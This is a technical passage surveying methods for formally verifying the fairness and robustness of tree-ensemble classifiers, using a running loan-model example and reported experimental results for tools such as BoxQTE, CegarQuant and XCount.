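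A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score of ln 4, or about 1.39, so changing only the sex can move this model's score by at least 2.77. The proof above 0.85 rules out extreme reversals for every possible person. But neither result shows whether the unfair pairs are common, which sex they disadvantage, or whether such people exist.

### Deriving conditions for fair treatment

A single counterexample makes the whole model count as unfair, even if the protected attribute affects hardly anyone. Calzavara and colleagues therefore look for applicants whom a model provably treats fairly. Their algorithm produces short logical conditions, such as "income below 40", and guarantees that changing the protected attribute of anyone who meets one of them would not change their label.

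The algorithm first computes a set of boxes U that contains every person whose label depends on the protected attributes. One way is to list the output configurations with VoTE, the enumeration tool described earlier. If two configurations have different labels and their boxes overlap on every unprotected feature, the algorithm adds both boxes to U. Because it adds whole boxes, U can be larger than necessary. If one box covers incomes from 40 to 100 and the other only incomes from 40 to 60, U will also contain people with incomes above 60, whom the model may treat fairly.

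The fair conditions then follow from U:

1. For each box and each feature, write down the ranges that lie outside the box. Each range is a candidate condition.
2. Compare each candidate with all the boxes in U. If it overlaps none of them, it is a proved fairness condition.
3. Join the remaining candidates in pairs, and drop any combination that is empty or that an already proved condition covers.
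4. Compare the new combinations with U, and repeat with longer ones until no candidates remain or the user stops the run.

In the loan model, U contains two boxes, one for each group, and both cover incomes from 40 upwards. The candidates are "income < 40", "group 0" and "group 1". Only the first avoids both boxes. Joining the other two gives an empty condition, since nobody belongs to both groups, so the algorithm ends with "income < 40". This result is correct, but a fairness condition guarantees only equal treatment, and here the lender rejects everyone with an income below 40.

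An example that Calzavara and colleagues give shows why longer conditions are necessary. Suppose U consists of these two boxes:

- Box A: 1 < x₁ ≤ 5 and 3 < x₂ ≤ 8
- Box B: 4 < x₁ ≤ 7 and 2 < x₂ ≤ 6

Each box produces four candidates. The candidates x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ > 7, x₂ ≤ 2 and x₂ > 8 avoid both boxes and need no further work. The condition x₁ > 5 avoids only box A, and x₂ > 6 avoids only box B, so combining them as "x₁ > 5 and x₂ > 6" avoids both boxes and gives a new fairness condition. The combination "x₁ > 5 and x₂ ≤ 3" still overlaps box B, so the algorithm has to refine or discard it.

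The method is sound even if stopped early, because it returns only conditions that overlap no box in U, though it may then return fewer of them. Calzavara and colleagues also prove that a full run is complete, meaning that its conditions cover everything outside U. If U is larger than necessary, even a full run will leave some people whom the model treats fairly without a proof.

### Coverage and running times

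Calzavara and colleagues tested the method on random forests with 5 to 13 trees, using sex as the protected attribute. They used the Adult, German and Health datasets; the task in Health is to predict ten-year mortality. They computed U with an earlier robustness tool that gives a conservative approximation, and they stopped the search after six rounds, so no condition had more than six parts.

The table shows the results for the largest forests in the main tests, which have 13 trees of depth at most 6. The random inputs are 100,000 artificial people generated to cover more of the domain than the test data.

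| Data set | Rows | Test rows proved fair | Random inputs proved fair | Time for six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | 99.4% | 76.5% | 30 min |
| German | 1,000 | 58.5% | 42.9% | 5 min |
| Health | 166,842 | 98.0% | 74.1% | 13 s |

The times exclude computing U, which took only seconds. A seventh round raised the figures for German to 62.5 and 51.4 per cent, which account for everything outside U. The people in U are not necessarily treated unfairly, because U may be too large. On the Adult data, someone who looked only at the test rows would conclude that sex almost never matters. A far larger share of the random inputs could be treated unfairly, although many of them may describe unlikely people.

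The full list can contain several hundred conditions, but a few cover most of the test rows outside U. The ten most useful conditions covered about 90 per cent of these rows on Adult and Health, and 20 conditions covered about 80 per cent on German. Coverage was lower on random inputs, where the best 20 conditions for Adult covered only about 30 per cent.

The most useful condition for the German model shows that credit ratings never depend on sex for people who have no checking account, have savings on record and have no other instalment plans. Another covers applicants without a checking account who ask for between 250 and about 7,460 marks and have no critical credit history. An auditor can read such conditions directly, and a bank could use them to decide which applications need human review.

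The method is limited mainly by model size, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of trees and their depth. An ensemble of 13 trees is small compared with the boosted models in other studies. Ahmad and colleagues left the tool out of their comparison because it supports only random forests and they could not get it to work with XGBoost models.

### A model that never uses the attribute

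A model can satisfy fairness through unawareness and still disadvantage a protected group by using a proxy, a feature that closely tracks the protected attribute. If the lender deletes the group from the data and retrains the model, no tree can test the group, so the check for S = {g} succeeds without any search. But suppose the data also contain the applicant's district, and nearly everyone in group 1 lives in one district where few others do. The new trees can split on the district instead and deny loans to almost the same people.

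Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that features outside the protected set may also carry discriminatory information. Oneto and Chiappa (2020) object more generally to definitions that relate only a model's outputs to the sensitive attributes. They argue that properly treating unfairness in the training data also requires considering how the other variables are related. They cite COMPAS, a risk assessment tool for US courts, as a case where ignoring these relationships led to unsuitable fairness criteria.

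A partial remedy is to add the proxy to S. With S = {district}, the verifier would compare applicants who have the same income but live in different districts, and the retrained loan model would fail again. But somebody has to decide which features count as proxies, because the verifier cannot work this out from a tree ensemble, which contains no information about who lives where. It is also hard to know where to stop adding proxies. Income may be correlated with the group too, but if S also contained income, only a model that gives everyone the same label could pass.

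The check is still useful as a minimum requirement. A model that fails it uses a protected attribute to decide at least one person's case, and nearly all the models that Ignatiev and colleagues tested failed. Deleting the attribute is not always an option, because it can leave identical rows with contradictory labels.

Ignatiev and colleagues also defend the criterion with a theorem about bias in data sets. They list conditions that any reasonable test for bias should meet, such as giving the same result when a feature's values are renamed, and prove that only fairness through unawareness meets them all. One condition is that two rows must always be enough to prove bias. This condition, which the researchers themselves call restrictive, excludes every statistical measure. The theorem is therefore a good argument for the criterion only if one already wants to judge fairness by comparing pairs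 of individuals.

### When the counterpart does not exist

Ignatiev and colleagues mention a bank that stores account numbers. No two clients have the same number, so no two rows of the data differ only in sex, and comparing actual clients can never reveal unfairness. A global check can reveal it because it can compare two imaginary clients with the same account number. But imaginary clients cause other problems, which Cooper and Bousdira (2026) analyse in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*.

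Some counterexamples describe people who cannot exist. Suppose a model stores "male" and "female" as two separate yes/no features, and gives a bonus to men who reached their goals and to women who reached their goals. If everyone in the domain is one or the other, the bonus depends only on the goals. But unless the formula includes this restriction, a solver can switch "male" off, leave "female" off as well, and report an unfair pair. Adding a constraint that exactly one of the two features is on in both x and x′ rules out such pairs.

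Constraints can also hide unfairness. In another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, only women can take a three-month parental leave. Suppose a company pays a bonus only to men. A woman who has taken this leave is denied the bonus because of her sex, but she cannot appear in a counterexample, because that would require a man who matches her in everything else, and the constraint rules out men who have taken the leave. The check would still detect the company's unfairness by comparing women who have not taken the leave with otherwise identical men. But if the unprotected features determined everyone's sex, no such pairs would exist, and a model that gives the bonus only to men would pass.

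Cooper and Bousdira therefore look at explanations instead of pairs. An explanation of a decision is a minimal set of the person's feature values that guarantees the decision for every possible person who shares them. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same people and more. The woman's leave guarantees that she gets no bonus, because it implies that she is a woman. Her sex alone also guarantees that she gets no bonus and covers more people, so it is the only explanation left. A decision is unfair if every remaining explanation contains a protected attribute.

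A stricter version requires all the remaining explanations to be free of protected attributes, and it can catch some proxies. Consider an adoption agency that approves a couple only if both partners are of the same race as the child. The protected feature is whether the partners are of the same race as each other. The rule never uses this feature, so it passes the check on pairs. But no mixed-race couple can adopt, so "the partners are of different races" is enough to guarantee a refusal, and the stricter version rejects the rule.

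If no constraint links protected and unprotected features, all these definitions agree, so the check on pairs is enough. This helps because that check is in coNP even with constraints, whereas the best known bounds for the explanation-based versions place them in classes that are probably harder.

These constraints exclude only impossible counterparts. Many others are possible but misleading, since a person of another sex or race might have had a different education, career and income. Despite its name, a check for causal discrimination changes only the protected attribute and keeps the other features fixed, so it measures the attribute's effect on the model's output but not its effects in society.

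### Group measures and the population

Group fairness compares whole groups instead of pairs of people. Its simplest form, demographic parity, requires the same approval rate in each group:

P(label(x) = 1 | g = 0) = P(label(x) = 1 | g = 1)

These are probabilities, so they have no value until somebody specifies how likely each kind of applicant is. For a tree ensemble, we can add them up over the output configurations:

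P(label(x) = 1 | g = k) = sum of P(x in B | g = k) over all boxes B with a score of at least zero

The trees determine the boxes and their scores, but not how many people are in each box. In the loan model, the approval rate of group 1 is zero in any population. The approval rate of group 0 is the share of its members who earn at least 40. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, this share is 60 per cent, and parity fails. The same model satisfies parity in a population where nobody in group 0 earns 40 or more.

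The two kinds of fairness can conflict, as Calzavara and colleagues note. Suppose 60 per cent of group 0 and 30 per cent of group 1 earn at least 40. A lender who approves everyone earning at least 40 satisfies independence but not parity. Lowering the limit for group 1 until 60 per cent of its members qualify would achieve parity but violate independence, because an applicant whose income lies between the two limits would get a loan only if they were in group 1.

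Verifiers for group measures therefore take a description of the population as a second input. *Fairness as a Program Property*, by Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, describes a method for proving or disproving the fairness of a decision-making program relative to a model of the population. *Justicia*, by Ghosh, Basu and Meel, verifies fairness measures relative to the data distribution, using stochastic satisfiability, which extends ordinary satisfiability with random variables.

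A proof of demographic parity is only as reliable as its population model. If the lender opens a branch in a city with different incomes, the approval rates change and the proof no longer applies. A proof of independence remains valid because it covers every applicant in the domain.

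## Global robustness and the problem of the decision boundary

Global robustness requires each input to have the same label as all the inputs near it, whereas a fairness check compares inputs that differ in a few chosen features. The loan model violates this requirement at an income of 40 in group 0, and a short argument shows that almost any useful model with continuous features must violate it somewhere.

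### Why only constant models pass

Suppose all features are continuous and a model gives two inputs, a and b, different labels. For any ε above zero, we can move from a to b in a straight line, in steps no longer than ε. Because a and b have different labels, the label changes during at least one step. The two ends of that step are at most ε apart and have different labels, so they form a counterexample.

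The argument holds for any model and any ε, however small, as long as the domain is connected, meaning that short steps lead from any input to any other. On such a domain, a model is globally robust only if it gives every input the same label.

The walk can't cross from one category to another in small steps. In the loan model, group 0 and group 1 are a distance of 1 apart, so for any ε below 1 the property compares people only within their own group. A lender who approved everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1 would satisfy it. Athavale and colleagues point out a related weakness in two earlier verifiers for neural networks, which divide the input space by its categorical features and compare only inputs in the same part. Their definition doesn't allow a label to depend on continuous features.

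Rounding the inputs does not solve the problem either. If incomes are whole numbers and ε is less than 1, no two different incomes are within ε of each other, so every model passes. If ε is 1 or more, the walk argument applies again. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses discretized inputs and a whole-number ε, and it still adds a confidence threshold to the definition.

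### Requiring confidence at one input

That threshold comes from Athavale and colleagues, whose confidence-based definition of fairness has a counterpart for robustness:

for all x, x′ in X: (|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i, and confidence(x) > κ) → label(x) = label(x′)

The idea is that a good model should be unsure near its decision boundary, where small changes have to be able to change the label. In a continuous model this works. Suppose the score of a two-class model changes by at most L per unit of distance. An input with a confidence above κ has a score more than ln(κ / (1 − κ)) away from zero, and a step of length ε moves the score by at most Lε. The label therefore can't change if

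Lε ≤ ln(κ / (1 − κ))

For any κ above 0.5, a small enough ε meets this condition.

Athavale and colleagues tested four small neural networks, with κ from 0.5 to 0.9 and ε from 0.001 to 1. For a network trained on the German credit data, they found counterexamples at confidence levels below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. A binary search for the lowest workable threshold took 45 seconds. For the other three networks, they proved robustness at all confidence levels above 0.5.

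Success at such low thresholds is suspicious. A continuous two-class model has a confidence of 0.5 only on the decision boundary, so a proof for κ = 0.5 would exempt almost no inputs. By the walking argument, the network could then never change its label along a continuous feature. The network for the Adult income data was 77 per cent accurate, hardly better than predicting a low income for everyone, so it may be nearly constant. Athavale and colleagues also warn that a model that is never confident satisfies the property vacuously.

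### Trees jump across the boundary

Zhao and colleagues apply the same definition to tree ensembles and also measure the share of inputs that satisfy it. Athavale and colleagues had to approximate softmax, which caused an error of up to 0.17 in the confidence for a three-class network. A two-class ensemble does not need this approximation, because confidence thresholds convert exactly to score thresholds.

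But the threshold removes fewer counterexamples than in a continuous model, because the score of a tree ensemble can jump over the low-confidence zone. At an income of 40, the loan model's score for group 0 jumps from −1 to 2.5. The model approves, with a confidence of 0.92, an applicant who earns exactly 40 and rejects one who earns 39.999. Reducing ε makes no difference, since some income below 40 is always within ε of it.

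The loan model is globally robust only if κ is at least 0.924. The model's confidence is higher than that only for people in group 1 who earn less than 40, at 0.953, and the lender rejects all of them. The lender could truthfully report that the model is globally robust at a confidence of 0.93, but this guarantee would cover no approved applicants.

The size of the problem varies between ensembles. When an input crosses a threshold, only the trees that use that threshold can change their output. An ensemble of many trees with small leaf values may therefore behave almost like a continuous model, unless many trees share the same threshold.

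We could also require confidence at both inputs, as Ahmad and colleagues do in their sensitivity query. The loan model's confidence is only 0.73 when it rejects an applicant in group 0 who earns 39.999, so it satisfies this version for κ ≥ 0.731.

This version suits an auditor looking for contradictory decisions that the model makes with high confidence, but it is too weak against an attacker. If a small change to a file moves the model's prediction from malware with 99 per cent confidence to harmless with 51 per cent, the attack has succeeded, but the pair is not a counterexample.

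### Limiting how far the score can move

Chen and colleagues, who studied security classifiers, propose several properties that avoid the boundary. One of them, small neighbourhood, limits the change in the score and ignores the label:

for all x, x′ in X: d(x, x′) ≤ ε → |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ c·ε

The distance d is the largest change in any feature, measured in standard deviations of that feature. Different labels are allowed, so a model that uses both labels can pass.

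A jump still counts in full, however small the distance. For the loan model, c·ε must be at least 3.5, so halving ε means doubling c. The property also protects labels only where the score is at least c·ε away from zero. Chen and colleagues chose these limits for three data sets:

| Data set | Neighbourhood (standard deviations) | Permitted change in score | Probability from which a positive label is safe |
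|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking websites | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| Twitter spam accounts | 0.1 | 5 | 0.993 |
| Twitter spam links | 1.5 | 15 | 0.9999997 |

The limit is strict for cryptojacking websites, which use their visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The limit for spam accounts, however, would allow a tiny change to lower the predicted probability of spam from 92 to 8 per cent.

The other properties concern features that an attacker can change cheaply. For spam accounts, these include the number of tweets and the length of the profile description, but not the number of followers, which is expensive to change. To find out which features are cheap to change, Chen and colleagues collected 6,125 offers to sell Twitter accounts from an underground forum. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, and those with longer names $298, so they treat name length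 as cheap to change only among names of at least five characters.

For both Twitter data sets, their stability property lets changes to cheap features move the score by at most 8. Their high-confidence property protects the label directly. For a set J of cheap features:

for all x, x′ in X: (xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i not in J, and σ(f(x)) ≥ 0.98) → f(x′) ≥ 0

The changes to the cheap features can be of any size. The property is one-sided, since it only prevents malicious inputs from passing as harmless. For the Twitter data, it covers changes to only one cheap feature at a time. Redundancy, a further property, sorts the cheap features into groups and requires an attacker to change features from at least two groups to overturn a confident detection.

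### Training until the proof succeeds

An ordinary XGBoost model for spam accounts violated all five properties: monotonicity, stability, high confidence, redundancy and small neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues therefore combine training and verification in a loop:

1. XGBoost adds one tree to the model.
2. An integer programming solver looks for a counterexample to each property. If there is none, the loop returns to step 1.
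3. The algorithm turns each counterexample into a constraint on the leaf values that produce the two scores.
4. It retrains the model for one pass through the data, subject to all constraints collected so far, and returns to step 2.

Suppose we wanted to limit the jump in the loan model to 3. The solver would return two applicants in group 0 with incomes just below and just above 40. Their scores are −2 + 1 and 2 + 0.5, so the constraint would require the second sum to exceed the first by at most 3. Retraining could satisfy it by lowering the 2 to 1.5. The constraint covers every pair of inputs that reaches the same leaves, not only the two the solver found.

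To retrain by gradient descent, the algorithm temporarily replaces the sharp tests with smooth ones. Retraining can then change the thresholds too, so the result is a set of if-then rules that may not form trees. Any model the loop returns has passed the verifier, but the loop can fail if no leaf values satisfy all the constraints.

The results for spam accounts were:

| Model | Spam caught | False alarms | Properties proved |
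|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% | none |
| XGBoost with monotone constraints | 86.7% | 2.7% | monotonicity |
| Loop, stability | 86.0% | 2.1% | stability |
| Loop, high confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% | high confidence, stability |
| Loop, small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% | small neighbourhood, stability |
| Loop, all five | 81.6% | 2.4% | all five |

The model with all five properties missed 18.4 per cent of spam accounts, against 13 per cent for XGBoost. For cryptojacking, a model with four properties still caught every malicious site, but the false alarm rate rose from 0.3 to 3.2 per cent. Neural networks trained for local versions of the properties did not acquire the global ones. Chen and colleagues found counterexamples for all of them on the spam links.

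The models are small, with at most ten rounds of boosting, and slow to train. The median training time was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, while ordinary XGBoost models took a minute.

### Resilience: looking beyond one test set

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, consider stability over the whole input space too strong in practice, because it essentially forbids a model to use the features that an attacker can change. This objection is fair if stability means that the label never changes, but less convincing if stability means a limit on how much the score changes. The high-confidence model for spam links also satisfies stability in this second sense, and it still benefits from the easily changed features, catching 97.6 per cent of the spam, compared with 79.9 per cent for a tree ensemble of the same size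 without them.

Calzavara and colleagues keep the test set but make its results apply more widely. They call a model stable at an input if no permitted manipulation changes the predicted label, and robust if that label is also correct. The share of test rows at which a model is robust depends on which rows are in the set. For a diabetes model with seven trees, they replaced every test row with a random nearby point, and repeated this 100 times. The share ranged from 63.0 to 70.1 per cent.

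A model is resilient at x if it is robust at x and stable at every point in a neighbourhood of x. Suppose an attacker can shift incomes by up to 1. An applicant in group 0 who earns 42 will get the loan whatever the attacker does. But if the neighbourhood extends 1.5 in each direction, it includes someone who earns 40.5, whose income the attacker can push below 40. The loan model is therefore robust but not resilient at 42.

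If the attacker can shift every feature by up to δ and the neighbourhood extends by ε, resilience is the same as local robustness with radius δ + ε, so it is still a property of individual test rows. In the example, this radius is 2.5, and the boundary is only 2 away.

The analysis behind it does produce a global result, though: a set of boxes that contains every input at which the model is unstable, computed without test data. For a single tree, the analysis records which inputs reach each leaf unchanged and which can reach it only through manipulation. In tree 1 of the loan model, incomes below 40 reach the left leaf unchanged, and incomes from 40 up to 41 can reach it if the attacker lowers them. Incomes of 40 or more reach the right leaf unchanged, and incomes from 39 up to 40 can reach it if the attacker raises them. The tree may therefore be unstable between 39 and 41.

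For an ensemble, the analysis collects such regions from all trees and checks the ensemble's possible labels before and after the manipulation:

- If both are the same single label, the region is stable, and the analysis drops it.
- If they have no label in common, the region is unstable, and the analysis keeps it.
- Otherwise, the analysis splits the region and checks the parts.

In the loan model, splitting the region by group rules out group 1, which the lender rejects in any case, and leaves group 0 with incomes between 39 and 41. The implementation covers forests whose trees vote for a class. If the trees' scores were summed instead, the analysis would have to consider every possible change of leaf from the start, because moving to a leaf with a different value can change the sum even if both values have the same sign.

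Every input outside the boxes is provably stable, even if the analysis stops early. A model that abstains inside the boxes is globally robust in the sense that two nearby inputs never get opposite labels, although one of them may get none. Abstaining this way requires no confidence threshold, so it works despite the jumps in a tree ensemble's output. If the manipulations are arbitrary changes to the protected attributes, the analysis also produces the boxes from which Calzavara and colleagues later derived their fairness conditions.

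The table shows results for forests of nine trees and an attacker who can change one feature. "Hardened" forests were trained with a method that takes attacks into account. The last two columns give the range that contains the true resilience. The lower limit comes from the analysis, and the upper limit comes from the least favourable of the random points.

| Data set | Training | Accuracy | Robust | Resilient, at least | Resilient, at most |
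|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | standard | 74.7% | 65.6% | 61.7% | 62.3% |
| Diabetes | hardened | 75.3% | 74.0% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
| Cod-rna | standard | 76.9% | 67.7% | 60.5% | 62.5% |
| Cod-rna | hardened | 75.0% | 71.4% | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| Breast cancer | standard | 96.3% | 94.1% | 88.9% | 93.3% |
| Breast cancer | hardened | 97.0% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 88.9% |

On the breast cancer data, the hardened forest looks better than the standard forest on the original test set, but its resilience is no higher and probably lower. Hardening seems to have moved the decision boundary just far enough from the available rows.

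The analysis took seconds for 9 trees of depth 3 and about 16 minutes for 17 trees, using 20 threads.

### Glitches: when the label flips back

At an ordinary decision boundary, the label changes once. Chandra and colleagues search for glitches, where the output changes and then changes back as one feature increases. The loan model has no glitches, but adding a third tree that subtracts 3 from the score for incomes from 60 up to 60.5 would create one. An applicant in group 0 would then be approved at an income of 59.9, refused at 60.2 and approved again at 60.6.

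In this example, both jumps are 3 and the outer points must be more than 0.5 apart, so the steepness (the smaller jump divided by this distance) can approach but never reach 6. The jump at an income of 40 has no maximum steepness, because the two incomes can be as close as we like. Steepness can therefore rank glitches in a tree ensemble, but not ordinary boundary crossings.

In a continuous model, the steepness of a glitch is at most L/2, where L is again the largest change in the score per unit of distance. This is because the two changes in score that make up a glitch happen over separate parts of the distance, and the shorter part is at most half of the total. Tree ensembles with jumps have no finite L, so this bound can't rule out steep glitches in them.

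The search problem is NP-complete. It uses three copies of the ensemble, one for each input, and requires the label to flip and then flip back. Chandra and colleagues tested 15 models, one feature at a time, with features scaled to the range from 0 to 1 and a minimum steepness of 0.001. Of the 1,061 searches with a MILP solver, 771 found a glitch, 266 proved there was none and 24 ran out of time. The SMT solver Z3 was much slower and timed out on every feature in ten of the models.

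These counts probably overstate the problem. With a minimum of 0.001, even a slight rise and fall spread over a feature's whole range can qualify. In 14 of the models, the steepest glitch the solver found had a steepness of at most 0.26, so its smaller jump was at most about a quarter of the distance it covered. The search timed out in five of these models, so steeper glitches may exist. The remaining model had a glitch with a steepness of 2.66.

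Chandra and colleagues found 5,440 robustness violations but only 177 glitches around sampled test points from ten models. In about 80 per cent of the robustness violations, the training data near the point contained both labels, so a decision boundary there was to be expected, although more than half of these cases came from a single model.

The narrower search also misses errors that a robustness check would find. If a model wrongly rejected everyone who earns between 40 and 80, its boundary would be in the wrong place, but the label would still change only once, and the search would find no glitch.

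## Counting violations instead of finding one

Most of the models in the last two sections failed their checks, but a single counterexample doesn't show how common violations are or where they occur. Zhao and colleagues measured how often age affects the decisions of two boosted models with 50 trees each. Changing only the age leaves the decision the same for 99.96 per cent of possible inputs to a credit model and 91.83 per cent of possible inputs to a bank marketing model. Both models fail the yes-or-no check, but violations are about 200 times as common in the bank marketing model.

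### The fair share and the number of sensitive regions

The percentages above are fair shares, meaning the proportion of inputs whose label stays the same whatever happens to the protected attributes. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced the idea, but measured the proportion of inputs whose label can change and called it the causal discrimination score. It assumed that every feature has finitely many values. Calzavara and colleagues object that such a score is only meaningful if one can list all the inputs. Using volume avoids this objection as long as every feature has a limited range. The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, and for a categorical feature such as sex, the number of values replaces the length.

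Zhao and colleagues extend the measure to their definition of fairness, which has a confidence threshold κ and tolerances for the unprotected features:

fair share = 1 − volume(unfair inputs with confidence above κ) / volume(all inputs with confidence above κ)

An input is unfair if it has at least one partner with which it violates the property. For the loan model, with no tolerance, the results are:

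| Confidence threshold | Inputs that count | Fair share |
|---|---|---|
| none | everyone | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | everyone except group 1 from 40 upwards | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | group 1 below 40, group 0 from 40 upwards | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | group 1 below 40 | 1.0 |

A higher threshold can therefore raise or lower the share of fair inputs. At a threshold of 0.9, all the unfair inputs are people in group 0 who get the loan. The model rejects their counterparts in group 1, but with too little confidence for them to be counted.

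Naik and colleagues count regions instead of measuring volume. Their regions are the cells of the grid formed by all the ensemble's thresholds. A region is sensitive if it has a partner region that meets three conditions:

- It lies in the same interval on every unprotected feature.
- At most d threshold tests on protected features give a different result.
- Its score differs by more than a chosen gap G.

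The loan model has four regions. The two groups' scores differ by 2 below an income of 40 and by 3 from 40 upwards. Two of the four regions are sensitive with a gap of 2.5, and all four are with a gap of 1.5.

The limit d matters if a protected feature has several thresholds. Suppose the scores for three age bands are 0, 2 and 4, and the required gap is 2.5. With d = 1, the count compares only neighbouring bands, whose scores differ by 2, so there are no sensitive regions. With d = 2, it also compares the youngest band with the oldest, whose scores differ by 4, which exceeds the gap.

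### Estimating the share by sampling

Galhotra and colleagues estimate their score with a tool called Themis, which doesn't need access to the trees. Themis generates random inputs, changes the protected attributes of each one and records how often the output changes. If this happens for a proportion p of r inputs, the margin of error is

z · √(p(1 − p)/r)

where z depends on the desired confidence. For the loan model, p is 0.6, so a margin of one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence takes about 9,220 samples.

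The formula is unreliable when violations are rare. If a sample contains none, p is zero and so is the calculated margin, however small the sample. In the credit model above, only about 1 input in 2,500 is unfair with respect to age, so a sample of 1,000 would contain no violation about two-thirds of the time.

### Splitting the domain until each part is fair

A verifier can instead prove that the model is fair on parts of the domain and add up their sizes. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) does this for neural networks. Its example is a small hiring network that takes an applicant's sex, interview score from 1 to 5 and years of experience from 0 to 5, which gives 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. FairQuant can't decide whether the network is fair for all 30 pairs at once, so it splits the domain by interview score. It proves fairness for the 12 pairs with a score of 4 or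 5 and, after another split, for the six pairs with a score of 3. At this point, it has shown that the network is fair for at least 60 per cent of the pairs.

Zhao and colleagues adapted this idea to tree ensembles in CegarQuant, which they used as a baseline. An SMT solver searches a region for a counterexample. If the solver finds none, the region counts as fair. Otherwise, CegarQuant splits the region in two and searches both parts.

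If CegarQuant repeatedly halves the income range of the loan model, it first proves fairness from 0 to 25 and then from 25 to 37.5. Its lower bound on the fair share approaches 0.4 but never reaches it. CegarQuant also keeps splitting the incomes from 50 to 100, where every applicant is unfair, because it cannot mark a region as entirely unfair. FairQuant, the tool that inspired this baseline, can mark such regions. Splitting at the ensemble's thresholds works much better here, since the first split, at 40, gives the exact fair share.

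### BoxQTE: from pairs of boxes to a volume

BoxQTE, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in December 2025, works with the boxes of the output configurations. Its SMT formula contains one variable per tree that records which leaf the input reaches, so every solution identifies a box. The method has four steps:

1. Find a box B in which the model's confidence exceeds κ. Exclude this combination of leaves from the formula and search again, until there are no more such boxes.
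2. For each box B, find all boxes B′ with the opposite label that contain a violating partner for some input in B.
3. For each B′, work out which part of B has partners there. On an unprotected feature, this is the overlap between B's interval and that of B′, after widening the latter by the tolerance at both ends.
4. Take the union of these parts and add its volume to the unfair total.

Taking the union prevents double counting. Suppose the loan model had a third group that was also refused at every income. The approved applicants in group 0 would then have violating partners in two boxes. Based on either box, all incomes from 40 to 100 would count as unfair, so adding the two volumes would give twice the volume of the applicants' own box. Different boxes B never overlap, so BoxQTE can process them in parallel and add the results.

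For the loan model with κ = 0.9, step 1 finds one box for group 0 with incomes from 40 upwards and one for group 1 with incomes below 40. The first box is entirely unfair, because the model refuses group 1 at the same incomes. The second has no violating partner, because the model refuses group 0 there too. If each group's full income range is 100 units, the first box has volume 60 and the second has volume 40, so the fair share is 40 / (60 + 40) = 0.4.

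BoxQTE can also give bounds before it has finished. Let V be the volume of the domain, K the volume of the confident boxes checked so far, U the unfair volume found in them, and L the volume of the boxes found so far in which confidence does not exceed κ. Then

(K − U)/(V − L) ≤ fair share ≤ (V − L − U)/(V − L)

The bounds for the loan model could develop as follows:

| Latest result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
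|---|---|---|
| group 0 from 40 upwards is unfair (K = U = 60) | 0 | 0.7 |
| the other two boxes have low confidence (L = 100) | 0 | 0.4 |
| group 1 below 40 is fair (K = 100) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The distance between the bounds is 1 − K/(V − L), so it shrinks fastest if BoxQTE checks the largest boxes first. This ordering hardly affected the total run time in the experiments, but it tightened the early bounds. In one run, they were 0.014 apart after 250 seconds, compared with 0.605 without the ordering. BoxQTE also saves time by not searching for partner boxes that could only mark parts of B already marked as unfair.

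### How BoxQTE compares with splitting and testing

Zhao and colleagues tested BoxQTE on XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3, trained on five data sets: Adult, Compas, German credit, the bank marketing data and records of US law students. They set no confidence threshold in this comparison. Each run had ten minutes and up to 17 parallel tasks. The tolerance was either zero or a tenth of each numerical feature's range. The table shows how often each method found the exact share:

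| Method | No tolerance (10 runs) | With tolerance (15 runs) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoxQTE | 10 | 15 | 131 s |
| CegarQuant, halving at random | 5 | 0 | 495 s |
| CegarQuant, splitting at tree thresholds | 9 | 0 | 228 s |
| CegarQuant, both | 6 | 0 | 499 s |

For each of the three CegarQuant versions, the final bounds were still 0.35 to 0.39 apart on average. But without a tolerance, splitting at the trees' thresholds worked nearly as well as BoxQTE and was sometimes faster. For sex in the Compas data, it took 5 seconds, while BoxQTE took 34.

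The tolerance matters because it moves the edges of the unfair regions away from the thresholds. If incomes in the loan model may differ by 10, someone in group 1 who earns 30 can be paired with an approved person in group 0 who earns 40. The unfair region for group 1 then starts at 30, although no tree splits there, and the fair share falls to 0.35.

The models are fairly small, and BoxQTE needed up to 557 of the 600 seconds on the law student data. Its running time grows with the number of pairs of boxes, so it rises steeply with ensemble size.

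BoxQTE can also generate test cases by sampling the unfair regions it computes. In ten runs without a tolerance, it computed the regions and then drew up to a million inputs from them. This took 50 seconds on average and gave about 504,000 distinct unfair inputs. Of four testing tools that ran for an hour each, the best, AFT, found about 41,000 on average, and Themis found 771. For age in the credit model, no testing tool found more than 1,930, while BoxQTE produced 999,987 in 32 seconds.

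This comparison favours BoxQTE, because the testing tools have no access to the trees. Once the regions are known, drawing another input from them takes almost no time, so the number of inputs is not very informative. The three runs in which the model was completely fair are more useful. BoxQTE proved fairness in less than a tenth of a second, probably because no tree used the attribute, while the testing tools searched for an hour and could not prove anything.

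### XCount: subtracting the trees one by one

XCount, which Naik and colleagues presented at the verification conference CAV in 2026, counts sensitive regions. It represents trees as algebraic decision diagrams. These resemble decision trees over yes/no variables, but all paths test the variables in the same order and identical subtrees appear only once. Each path ends in a number. In XCount, the variables are the results of the threshold tests. Software can add or subtract two diagrams directly to produce another.

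The obvious approach adds up the diagrams of all the trees, makes a second copy of the sum with separate variables for the protected features, and subtracts one copy from the other. The result contains every possible difference between two scores. The approach then replaces each difference with 1 if it exceeds G and with 0 otherwise, and counts the paths that lead to 1, weighting each path by the number of regions it covers. However, the sum of many trees can become too large to fit in memory.

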